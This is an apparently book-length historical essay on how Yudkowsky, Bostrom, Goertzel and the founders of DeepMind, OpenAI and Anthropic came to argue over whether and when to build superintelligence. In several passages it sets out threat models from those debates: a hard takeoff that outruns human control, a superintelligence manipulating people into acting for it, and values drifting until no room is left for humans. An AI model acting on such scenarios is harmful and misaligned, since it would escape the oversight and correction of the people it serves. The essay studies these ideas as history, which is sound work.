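His surviving list posts do not establish the date either. On 9 December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see research organisations work on raising human intelligence, and offered his own ideas to anyone who would pay at least $100 million a year and solve the legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He specialised in AI because too few people cared about human enhancement to support it, "and Moore's Law goes on ticking" (computers kept getting faster). He still felt pressed for time, even if he had already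 decided to stop. In April 2003 he was still recruiting people to build an AI. He told SL4 that the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract by writing a book on rationality.

Yudkowsky's essays about his early views make him seem more naive about the danger of superintelligence than the records show he was. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he says he had assumed that any movement towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger". But in 1996 he had written that people might be ground up for spare atoms, and in 2000 that superintelligence might be worth building even if it were sure to exterminate humanity. He knew about the danger but had a theory on which it was not a reason against building superintelligence.

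### What he still thought about regulation

Yudkowsky did not turn against technology in general. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) he recalls reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at age nine. The book was a reply to people who predicted famine and feared nuclear power. Yudkowsky grew up seeing scientists and engineers as the good side in a long struggle, and he believed that anyone who said technology has risks as well as benefits secretly wanted to regulate it to death.

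Yudkowsky still thought in 2008 that a good deal of evidence supported this attitude, and gave the slow approval of medicines in the United States as an example. He cited an estimate that the FDA's longer process prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs, but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. The estimate leaves out drugs that nobody developed because approval costs too much. A commenter in the debate he was recalling had mentioned thalidomide, a drug that caused about 10,000 birth defects worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where it was not on general sale. He answered that people easily notice such disasters but not the deaths caused by delay.

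He thought that people who warned of the harm done by government regulation were "more or less correct", and doubted that a government would do anything sensible about Friendly AI. But he now had equally little hope that scientists or private companies would. His view of mistakes that nobody survives had changed. When a bad drug kills some of the people who take it, doctors can stop prescribing it, but nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone. He no longer believed, as he had as a boy, that "Lives could be lost, but not the Future".

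In 2008, he thought excessive caution killed tens of thousands of people a year, but he made an exception for technologies that could kill everyone. This position is hard to reconcile with the charge that the field opposes progress by nature.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The Singularity Institute still intended to build a superintelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) set out what the superintelligence should do once it was running. He described how the Institute would find money and people, solve the technical problems, and "finally set a superintelligence in motion" before anyone else produced a dangerous one.

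Yudkowsky starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

In most cases, people would also have to think longer or become better people before they chose well. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had developed further together. It would do this for all of humanity and act where the results agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need much more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to keep them away from a disaster.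 If the results were too chaotic, it would ask a programmer or shut itself down.

The proposal kept part of his old hope, that the machine would find answers its makers did not have. In 1996 he had expected those answers to be valid for every possible mind. Now they depended on facts about human beings, and a machine would look for them only if somebody built it to.

Yudkowsky divided the problem into three tasks. The easiest in theory was to keep a well-specified goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself. Choosing something good for the AI to do was harder, and the hardest was designing a form of goal that did not automatically wipe out humanity. He warned that faster computers make it easier to build a dangerous AI by trial and error but do not help anyone build a Friendly one.

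The Institute's tax filings show the aim of building changing gradually. The *Timeline* gives these missions:

| Filings for | Main aim | What else the mission includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Nothing |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Support research and build a research community |
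| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Build a research community and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| 2013–2015 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" | Research, awareness and advice; "as necessary", build such an intelligence |

In the first two versions of the mission in its tax filings, the Institute was to make the AI itself. By 2013 it was to do so only if necessary, and no version opposed creating one. These statements are weak evidence of what the staff did day to day, and the 2007 version dates from the year Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, became director of research.

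Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had suggested regulating and restricting technologies such as AI worldwide. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Institute replied in their 2010 paper that AI could help to cure diseases and reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that these benefits, together with the competitive advantages, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. The Institute preferred to promote Friendly AI, though it also recommended international cooperation to avoid an arms race. It described itself as too small to do all the necessary research.

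### The dispute over the plan to build

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, questioned the plan from the start. In 2004 he suggested that the Institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring other routes, such as raising human intelligence once that became possible. In a later post he proposed trying to delay all significant AI work until a generation of more intelligent researchers had grown up.

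In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors. He asked readers to imagine that it had built a superintelligence, had a formal argument that the machine was Friendly, and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the argument. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the Institute then switched the machine on. The argument might contain a mistake, its definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might misunderstand the world in a way that only showed later. He quoted Wei Dai's remark that cryptographers still find errors in security proofs after decades of practice. Karnofsky used Yudkowsky's own view that small errors are fatal to argue that nobody should trust the Institute's solution.

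Karnofsky proposed building AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which compares routes and shows the user the best one but does not drive the car. He thought a very intelligent AI could work the same way if its programmers had it display its conclusions and did not instruct it to act on them. It could then help people solve the problem of Friendliness. Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute by then, conceded that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered in clear writing.

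At the 2013 meeting Karnofsky repeated that many of the hardest problems could wait for better tools. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Yudkowsky answered that progress might be too fast to leave time for this, and that an AI able to help with such problems might not be safe. A MIRI research fellow took a position close to Karnofsky's in an online discussion, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve the problem in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs not much more able than humans, running 1,200 times as fast, should solve it in under a month. Wei Dai replied that such AIs would probably be better at making AI more powerful than at the philosophy needed to make it Friendly.

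In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) argued that the Institute's old plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. In his view, the Institute would have built its own controversial moral philosophy into the machine. A small team could not have been confident of finding every hidden danger, so launching would have been reckless, and the plan was pointless if the team was too careful to launch. Success would have given a few people power over the whole world, which most of the world would not have agreed to. He also thought the plan had encouraged others to join the race.

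Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who called his reply partly devil's advocacy, said that supporters had always known the plan was bad but thought every alternative was worse. More geniuses, for example, would speed up dangerous AI research as well as safety research. A list of one plan's faults therefore proves little without a comparison to other plans.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that MIRI's main strategy had been to build such an AI. In about ten years of regular contact with its researchers, he had understood that the plan was to do technical work on alignment, create a public research field, and help important decision-makers think more clearly. After rereading the old discussions, he accepted that there had been a real debate and that several people had argued for building one.

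Habryka's experience begins around 2015, after the period in dispute. The earlier evidence supports Wei Dai about the aim. At the 2013 meeting Yudkowsky said that the rest of the world was not dealing with the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He added that the work did not have to happen in MIRI's basement, but would need a project far more concerned about safety than any that existed. In the online discussion about MIRI's chances, a reply, evidently his, defines success as "actually constructing an FAI" (Friendly AI). He thought an organisation that only lectured others would never face the hardest problems.

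However, Habryka's description fits how the staff spent their time. Muehlhauser told the 2013 meeting that for most of its history the organisation had mainly worked on strategy, community-building and rationality training. Wei Dai could not recall Yudkowsky or MIRI saying in those years that nobody should build AGI. They held that its builders should first learn how to make it Friendly.

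## Nick Bostrom and the transhumanist argument for caution

Yudkowsky turned cautious when he stopped believing that a superintelligence would work out right and wrong for itself. Nick Bostrom, who belonged to the same email list, had a different reason for caution. He valued what humanity might become so highly that he thought the risk of losing it outweighed almost any gain from speed. He later came to fear a permanent ban on AI for the same reason.

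### From transhumanism to existential risk

As a teenager in Sweden, Bostrom took a library book of German philosophy to a forest clearing and decided there to devote his life to study. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), he went on to take degrees in subjects from philosophy to computational neuroscience and spent his little spare time with other transhumanists. In 1998 he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom later wrote that they wanted to include transhumanists of all political views and build a movement that academics could respect.

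The Association's founding declaration named two possible tragedies. People might lose the benefits of new technology through technophobia and needless prohibitions, or a disaster or war involving advanced technology might wipe out intelligent life. Bostrom has warned of both ever since, though his emphasis has varied.

Bostrom already thought superintelligence might come within his lifetime. His 1997 paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?" compared estimates of the brain's computing power with the growth of computer hardware, and made a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century.

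Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" gave the field one of its central terms. Its definition of existential risk, which *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) repeated, includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. What counts as an existential risk therefore depends on what a person takes that potential to be. For a transhumanist, it includes minds and lifespans far beyond ours. Bostrom therefore counted some futures in which people survive as existential catastrophes. In one of these, a misguided world government stops technological progress and humanity never develops beyond its current state.

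Bostrom's transhumanism led to caution because it raised the stakes. People have strong reasons to prevent extinction even if they expect the future to resemble the present, and they have more to lose if they expect it to be far better. Delaying that better future is a smaller loss than a catastrophe that prevents it from ever happening.

### Differential technological development

In the 2002 paper Bostrom also proposed a policy he called differential technological development, which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against other dangers. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a feasible technology with large commercial uses, but he thought people could influence how fast each technology arrived, and so the order in which they came. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many groups could build the weapons.

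The policy is hard to apply to superintelligence, which could cause extinction but could also prevent most other causes of it. Bostrom took up this problem in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003). He illustrated the danger with a paperclip-making AI, but concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, seemed to minimise the overall risk.

Yudkowsky had argued much the same in 2000, though without the great care, because he wanted superintelligence in place before nanotechnology arrived. Bostrom still held a version of this view in November 2023, when Florence Read interviewed him for the online magazine UnHerd. He told her that if advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI arrive in that order, people must survive three separate dangers, but that if AI comes first and goes well, it can deal with the other two.

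Bostrom added that people need time to prepare for AI, and this need can reverse the conclusion, as it can in Yudkowsky's argument. Whether to speed up or slow down AI therefore depends on how much preparation would reduce its risks.

### Lives lost per second of delay

*Astronomical Waste* opens with the cost of waiting. Bostrom imagines a civilisation that has spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and runs human minds on computers powered by stars. He estimates what each moment of delay loses:

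1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. Advanced technology could draw about 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. Each star could therefore run 10²⁵ minds, and all the stars together 10³⁸.
4. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses roughly 10²⁹ lives, with some rounding up.

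For readers who doubt that a computer could run a person, Bostrom repeats the calculation with ten billion biological people around each star, and the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favour the greatest possible haste. If the civilisation lasted a billion years and every year were equally good, a delay of 10 million years would lose one hundredth of its total value. Raising the chance of ever reaching that civilisation by one percentage point would gain about the same amount. Bostrom puts the break-even delay at over 10 million years, since galaxies last for billions.

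The number of lives per second doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. The result depends only on the length of the future.

The argument assumes that possible future lives count fully, so that a happy life that never begins is a loss of the same kind as a life cut short. It also assumes that lives in the distant future count for almost as much as lives today. If their value shrinks by only 1% for each year into the future, the break-even delay falls from ten million years to one year.

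Bostrom's calculation also shows only how much it is worth giving up to reduce risk. It does not show that slowing down AI would reduce risk. Even so, people who want special rules for AI often rely on it. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a critique of their view, identifies Bostrom's essay as the source of the belief that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing policy, medicine or even war. Longtermists hold that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

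### The same sum for people alive now

Bostrom recognized in 2003 that the answer changes for anyone who holds a "person-affecting" view, which counts what happens to actual people and gives no weight to creating new ones. On such a view, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short. If nobody alive today will see humanity spread through the galaxy, each person would lose perhaps 40 years on average, a loss that Bostrom placed in the same range as the harm from world poverty and disease.

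But Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of living people reaching that future below about 1%, given how often technological forecasts fail. Anyone who accepts that the chance is at least that high has a strong reason to want speed as well as safety, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives will miss that future entirely.

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Suppose superintelligence would either end death for everyone on the day it arrived or kill everyone. A year's delay would then deprive 0.75% of people of their chance at an indefinitely long life. The delay would offset that loss if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by somewhat less than 0.75 percentage points, since some of the people who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. The required reduction is about 0.6 points if the risk starts at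 20%, and about 0.4 points if it starts at 50%.

A one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a delay of about sixteen months if only living people count, and ten million years if all possible future lives count. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore still differ this much over how long to wait.

The calculation for living people simplifies a great deal. People who never aged would still die in accidents, and no treatment would reach everybody at once. It counts the death of a ninety-year-old and the death of a child as equal losses, which makes sense only if both would otherwise live indefinitely. It leaves out wars and epidemics during the wait, so it may understate the harm of delay. It also omits how much living people care about their descendants and humanity's survival, which makes extinction look less bad than most of them would consider it.

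### The Future of Humanity Institute and *Superintelligence*

Bostrom wrote all these papers before he had an institute. In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed.

The Future of Humanity Institute's first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. AI was not yet the institute's main subject. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and fellow Extropian, was one of only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in the early years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the institute sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. It wound down its enhancement work from about 2010, because enhancement seemed likely to matter much less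 in the coming years than AI and global catastrophes.

This is poor evidence for the claim that money moved the field towards restriction. Bostrom's warnings predated the institute, and its early grants drew the staff towards a transhumanist subject and away from AI risk. Elon Musk's donation, which Ough calls the first major funding for technical work on AI safety, came after the staff had made AI a priority.

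In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which opens with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to help them build their nests. They go looking for an owl's egg before any of them knows how to tame an owl, and only one sparrow objects. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an Oxford Martin School interview about the book, he said that the danger lies in a machine's mind rather than a robot's body. A superintelligence with no physical means of acting might manipulate people into doing things for it.

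Bostrom kept his transhumanist hopes in the book. In its last sentence, he looks forward to a "compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". He also devoted a section to his 2003 point that someone who gives moral weight only to existing people has more reason to hurry.

Musk and Bill Gates recommended the book, and Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. But according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction. One of them, Oren Etzioni, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex".

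Oxford froze the institute's hiring in 2020, after long friction over administration, and closed it in April 2024. In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996. It concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure. Critics have since used the email and his transhumanism against the whole field.

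### The fear of a permanent ban

In the 2023 interview with Read, Bostrom said it would be tragic if people never developed advanced AI, because he thought every path to a really great future led through superintelligence. He had begun to worry that fear might stigmatise AI so much that nobody could say anything good about it, and that a permanent ban might follow. People might decide to wait a thousand years, and he doubted that civilisation would stay on track that long.

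The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* called this an about-face, which the record does not support. Bostrom had told IBTimes UK in 2015 that it would be a "great tragedy" if nobody ever developed human-level AI, and his 2002 paper had already listed a permanent end to technological progress among the existential catastrophes. In 2023 he still wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was. As Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Bostrom spent about four fifths of the interview on existential risk before he came to the danger of overshooting. He did consider a permanent ban more likely than he had a year before, though still unlikely.

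When Ough spoke to him in 2024, Bostrom was promoting *Deep Utopia*, a book about life after a successful transition to superintelligence. He said there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking. He had written about the risks when that seemed urgent, and now wanted to write about what could follow if the transition went well.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) details what the person-affecting view implies. Bostrom compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in a risky operation but will certainly die without one. He rejected the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette.

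His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If nobody aged and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching gives the longer life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%.

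This threshold shows how little the model takes into account. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the share of the population that dies. By the same formula, it would then be acceptable to kill almost 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years.

A second model allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. Another year's wait is worthwhile as long as the safety it buys adds more expected years of life than ordinary deaths take away. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

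(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105, and people should launch when the risk of universal death is about 19%. They would wait about nine years if the risk started at 50%, and eight months if it started at 20%.

The figure of 2.5% overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It comes from spreading deaths evenly over time, but most people's deaths are decades away, and only about 0.75% of people die each year. With 0.75% in the formula, people should launch once the risk falls to about 6%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% grows to about twenty years. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the best answer lies between the results for 2.5% and 0.75%, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older.

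In later versions of the model, Bostrom added a preference for benefits that come sooner, a better quality of life after the launch, and aversion to risk. He also divided the wait into the time before AGI exists and the time between its creation and its full use. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. For many settings of the model, the best plan is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years.

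The plan depends on somebody being able to pause at that point. A developer with a long lead could do so alone, but Bostrom admits that the current leader is only a few months ahead. He thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period. He is more wary of a government moratorium or a worldwide ban, which might push the work into military programmes, require totalitarian enforcement, or become permanent, the outcome he fears. He writes that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

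Bostrom does not require proof of safety before superintelligence is built. In the version of his model that includes safety tests, developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Yudkowsky set himself a much stricter condition in 2002, when he decided not to proceed until he knew it was safe.

### Replies to the 2026 paper

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his views about AI, was dismayed. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he objected that Bostrom had published the analysis for living people first and left future generations for later, when it might be too late. He also thought that few people would accept anything near a 95% risk of extinction in return for a very long life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and complained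 that Bostrom had not mentioned consent.

LessWrong readers raised further objections to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One pointed out that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble the whole species on a slim chance of immortality. Another argued that adding up healthy years leaves out living people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. A defender of Bostrom's approach replied that most people show far more concern for living relatives than for distant descendants. He cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

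Bostrom answered that he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might deserve a voice in a "moral parliament", in which a person unsure about ethics lets several theories influence a decision. He said that his earlier papers had worked out a different theory just as one-sidedly, and that he still had to do the analysis for future generations.

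This answer makes the 2026 paper compatible with *Astronomical Waste*, since their results differ mainly because they count different people. The answer only partly addresses the complaint about presentation. Bostrom states the assumption early in the paper, but he then calls surgery the appropriate comparison for superintelligence without adding that this is true only if future generations do not count.

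Another reader of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* asked why Bostrom had treated medical progress without superintelligence as a side issue, when it might save the same lives with less danger. Bostrom agreed that better treatments for ageing would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, though he thought progress had been slow. In the paper, he imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Most people alive could then expect to live through another fifty years of safety research, and he writes that it might make sense to wait that long.

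## Builders from the same circles: Goertzel, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both came to think that people should learn how to make superintelligence safe before building it. Others who had shared their hopes went on building AI. Some argued that nobody could learn enough about safety without real systems to study, and others argued that somebody careful had to keep competing.

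### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel was an AGI researcher and a committed transhumanist. In 2010 he chaired Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, and wrote that he would like to become "a transhuman superbeing". He hoped everyone else would have the same chance but did not want to force it on anyone.

His main project was OpenCog, an attempt to build AGI with open-source software. Goertzel's company Novamente and Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute gave it its first funding in 2008, even though Yudkowsky had resolved in 2002 not to build an AI himself until he knew it was safe. Goertzel used the title of director of research at the Institute during that time, but he wrote in a 2010 essay on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that OpenCog was the only research he ever directed there. The relationship weakened after Michael Vassar took over the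 Institute, and Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

Goertzel wrote the essay after people influenced by the Institute had filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail. One of them compared going ahead without complete certainty about safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel called their belief the "Scary Idea": anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He had found no clear argument for it in print, so he put one together himself:

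1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile. An AGI with roughly human values might soon drift towards values that leave no room for people.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it will quite probably improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it. Writers on AI call this a "hard takeoff".
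4. Unless the AGI started from a provably Friendly design, it will then probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, but he wondered whether great intelligence brings a sense of connection with the universe that makes a mind reluctant to destroy others. He said he was no more confident in this idea than in its opposite. It was a much weaker version of what Yudkowsky had believed in 1996.

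He disagreed more with the rest. He thought human values were robust because they have changed throughout history and take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but only after an AGI had clearly shown the intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. He thought the odds of a good outcome after a takeoff would depend on features of AGIs that nobody had yet built or studied.

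Goertzel's reply about values misses part of the worry. Even values that survive a great deal of change in people can be very hard to put into a machine. He came close to admitting this later in the essay, where he called human values nebulous and said people mostly grasp them without being able to state them. He concluded that an AGI should learn them by living among people. But as Yudkowsky argued at the 2013 meeting, a machine can understand what people value and still pursue something else.

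Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about an ideal computer applies to a real one only if current physics is right, and physicists have revised their theories before. Nobody knew how to turn "Friendliness" into a goal precise enough for a proof. He also suspected that any AGI with a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would have needed far too much computing power to run.

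If he was right, no builder could ever meet the Institute's condition. That would be a reason to replace it with one that builders could meet, but it would not make an unproven AGI any less dangerous.

Goertzel planned to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot maids, and to study their ethics by experiment. Once researchers had a solid theory, humanity would decide together whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard people against dangerous technology. He accepted that a pause might be right, but only after AGI existed. Bostrom's 2026 plan follows a similar order, reaching AGI quickly and then waiting. Both plans fail if a hard takeoff comes before anyone can pause development.

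Goertzel's reasons for haste were ones Yudkowsky had given in his early writing. Goertzel argued that people die every day of causes that AGI could remove, that other dangerous technologies are on their way, and that unaided human minds may not cope with them. He did not believe that people would ever voluntarily halt technological progress. He told anyone who would hold back AGI over speculative fears, "you're killing my grandma". In 2000, Yudkowsky had similarly wanted to save his four grandparents.

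Two years later, Luke Muehlhauser debated these questions with Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), starting with what they agreed on. Both thought that involuntary death is bad and technology can prevent it, that people can enhance themselves by merging with machines, and that humanity is on a risky course. People who shared all these beliefs could still disagree about building AGI.

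### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Shane Legg reached much the same conclusion as Goertzel. In 2008 he told Yudkowsky that he doubted anyone could solve the safety problem without a concrete AI design, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind.

Legg had several links to the Singularity Institute, some better supported by evidence than others. According to an article cited in Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. That year, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence by 2010 and thought delay could only do harm. If the article is right, Legg probably encountered Yudkowsky's case for building AGI before his case for caution.

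Legg later wrote a doctoral thesis in Switzerland that proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence. It won him a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to his TEDAI speaker biography, *Shane Legg*. He is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind and leads its technical AGI safety team, so he works on safety with real systems, as he had said somebody would have to.

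The article that Wei Dai cites also credits Yudkowsky with making an introduction to Peter Thiel, an investor who later turned against the safety movement. Wei Dai searched online for Yudkowsky's reasons and found none. Yudkowsky may have hoped that a laboratory would be better if its founders knew about the danger, but this is a guess. By then he had believed for years that a hastily built superintelligence would kill everyone.

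Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from the internet telephone service Skype, also came to DeepMind through Yudkowsky. He was a sceptic until March 2009, when the two talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* describes him as an early backer and board member of DeepMind. He feared the technology and wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". His fund did not invest in the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

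### OpenAI as a counterweight

OpenAI is linked to these circles mostly by fear of unsafe AI. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He and Elon Musk, another founder, had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Fortune (2020) reported that Bostrom's views had influenced Musk, who also gave money to Bostrom's institute. It described OpenAI as originally a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind.

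Altman gave Yudkowsky a larger role, writing on Twitter in February 2023 that he had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when few took the idea seriously, and had been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman would know why he started OpenAI, but this was a short post about a man who had become one of his company's harshest critics, and he may partly have been teasing.

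OpenAI's founders took an argument about risk from people in those circles, but that doesn't make OpenAI a transhumanist project. Someone can accept the argument without wanting to live for centuries or copy a mind into a computer. Tallinn's role was also smaller than some reports suggest. Fortune called him an early backer, but Semafor, which interviewed him, reported that he offered to pay for OpenAI's safety research and never put money into the company.

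Dario Amodei worked on safety at OpenAI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reproduces a July 2017 interview in which he described a safety team of two, himself and Paul Christiano, with a third member about to join. He worried that an arms race would lead companies to neglect safety, and hoped that the laboratories would cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

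This is one participant's memory of an argument that his side lost. It is still relevant to the idea that one laboratory can be a counterweight to another, because the counterweight has to keep up with the other laboratory. That takes money, and investors more readily fund a company that might win.

### Amodei, Tallinn and the founding of Anthropic

Amodei had known the Institute's arguments since at least May 2011, when he joined Holden Karnofsky and Tallinn on a phone call about its work. In the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted the comparison because he thought there might be no bomb, or one very different from what people imagined. He thought the steps they took to defuse it might even be "the ones most likely to set off the bomb".

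Alexander dates Amodei's first discussion of the danger to 2013, but Amodei was already discussing it in 2011. Alexander is right that Amodei took part in these debates before he had an AI company, or any job in the industry, to promote. But the transcripts do not support, in Amodei's case, Alexander's claim that laboratory leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" in those days. In 2011 Amodei suspected that ideas such as "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI might not apply to anything. At the 2013 meeting with Yudkowsky, he still found several of the Institute's fears implausible.

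At that meeting, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt disagreed with Yudkowsky on two points relevant to what Amodei did later. According to MIRI's summary, they thought that an AI that simply answered questions was fairly plausible, and that its internal workings should not be too hard to examine. Yudkowsky thought such a system would be really hard to build, and he expected the insides of an AI to be opaque at first and to become partly transparent only later.

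Amodei was right about building systems that answer questions, and his company, Anthropic, sells one. Yudkowsky's forecast was better on transparency, since Anthropic's research aims at its launch still included tools for making large models more interpretable.

Amodei also described the likely technology quite well. In the transcript published by Open Philanthropy, he imagined that Google might build a general vision system within 10 or 20 years using statistical methods like those of neural networks, and asked whether such a system would already be unsafe. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to use one in a Friendly AI, as long as it only formed beliefs about the world and made no decisions. He was much more nervous about systems that chose actions or changed themselves.

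Amodei left OpenAI during the pandemic and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and others. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. Tallinn, who had met Amodei through MIRI, got in touch at once. He led the company's first large investment round, a $124 million raise that Anthropic (2021) announced in May 2021. In the announcement, the company promised research to make large AI systems more steerable, interpretable and robust, and did not mention superintelligence, longer lives or human enhancement.

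Tallinn was glad a company focused on safety would exist, but he also thought, "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the race. He did not take a board seat himself, and argued for giving one to Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director. Later he told Semafor that his plan to steer AI through investment had failed. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen, but was not sure anyone should be doing what it did.

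Karnofsky, who argued in 2012 against trusting the Institute to launch a superintelligence, now works at Anthropic. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that if Anthropic slowed down, some of its competitors would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit people who wanted to work at the frontier. In 2008, Legg had said much the same about teams that put safety first.

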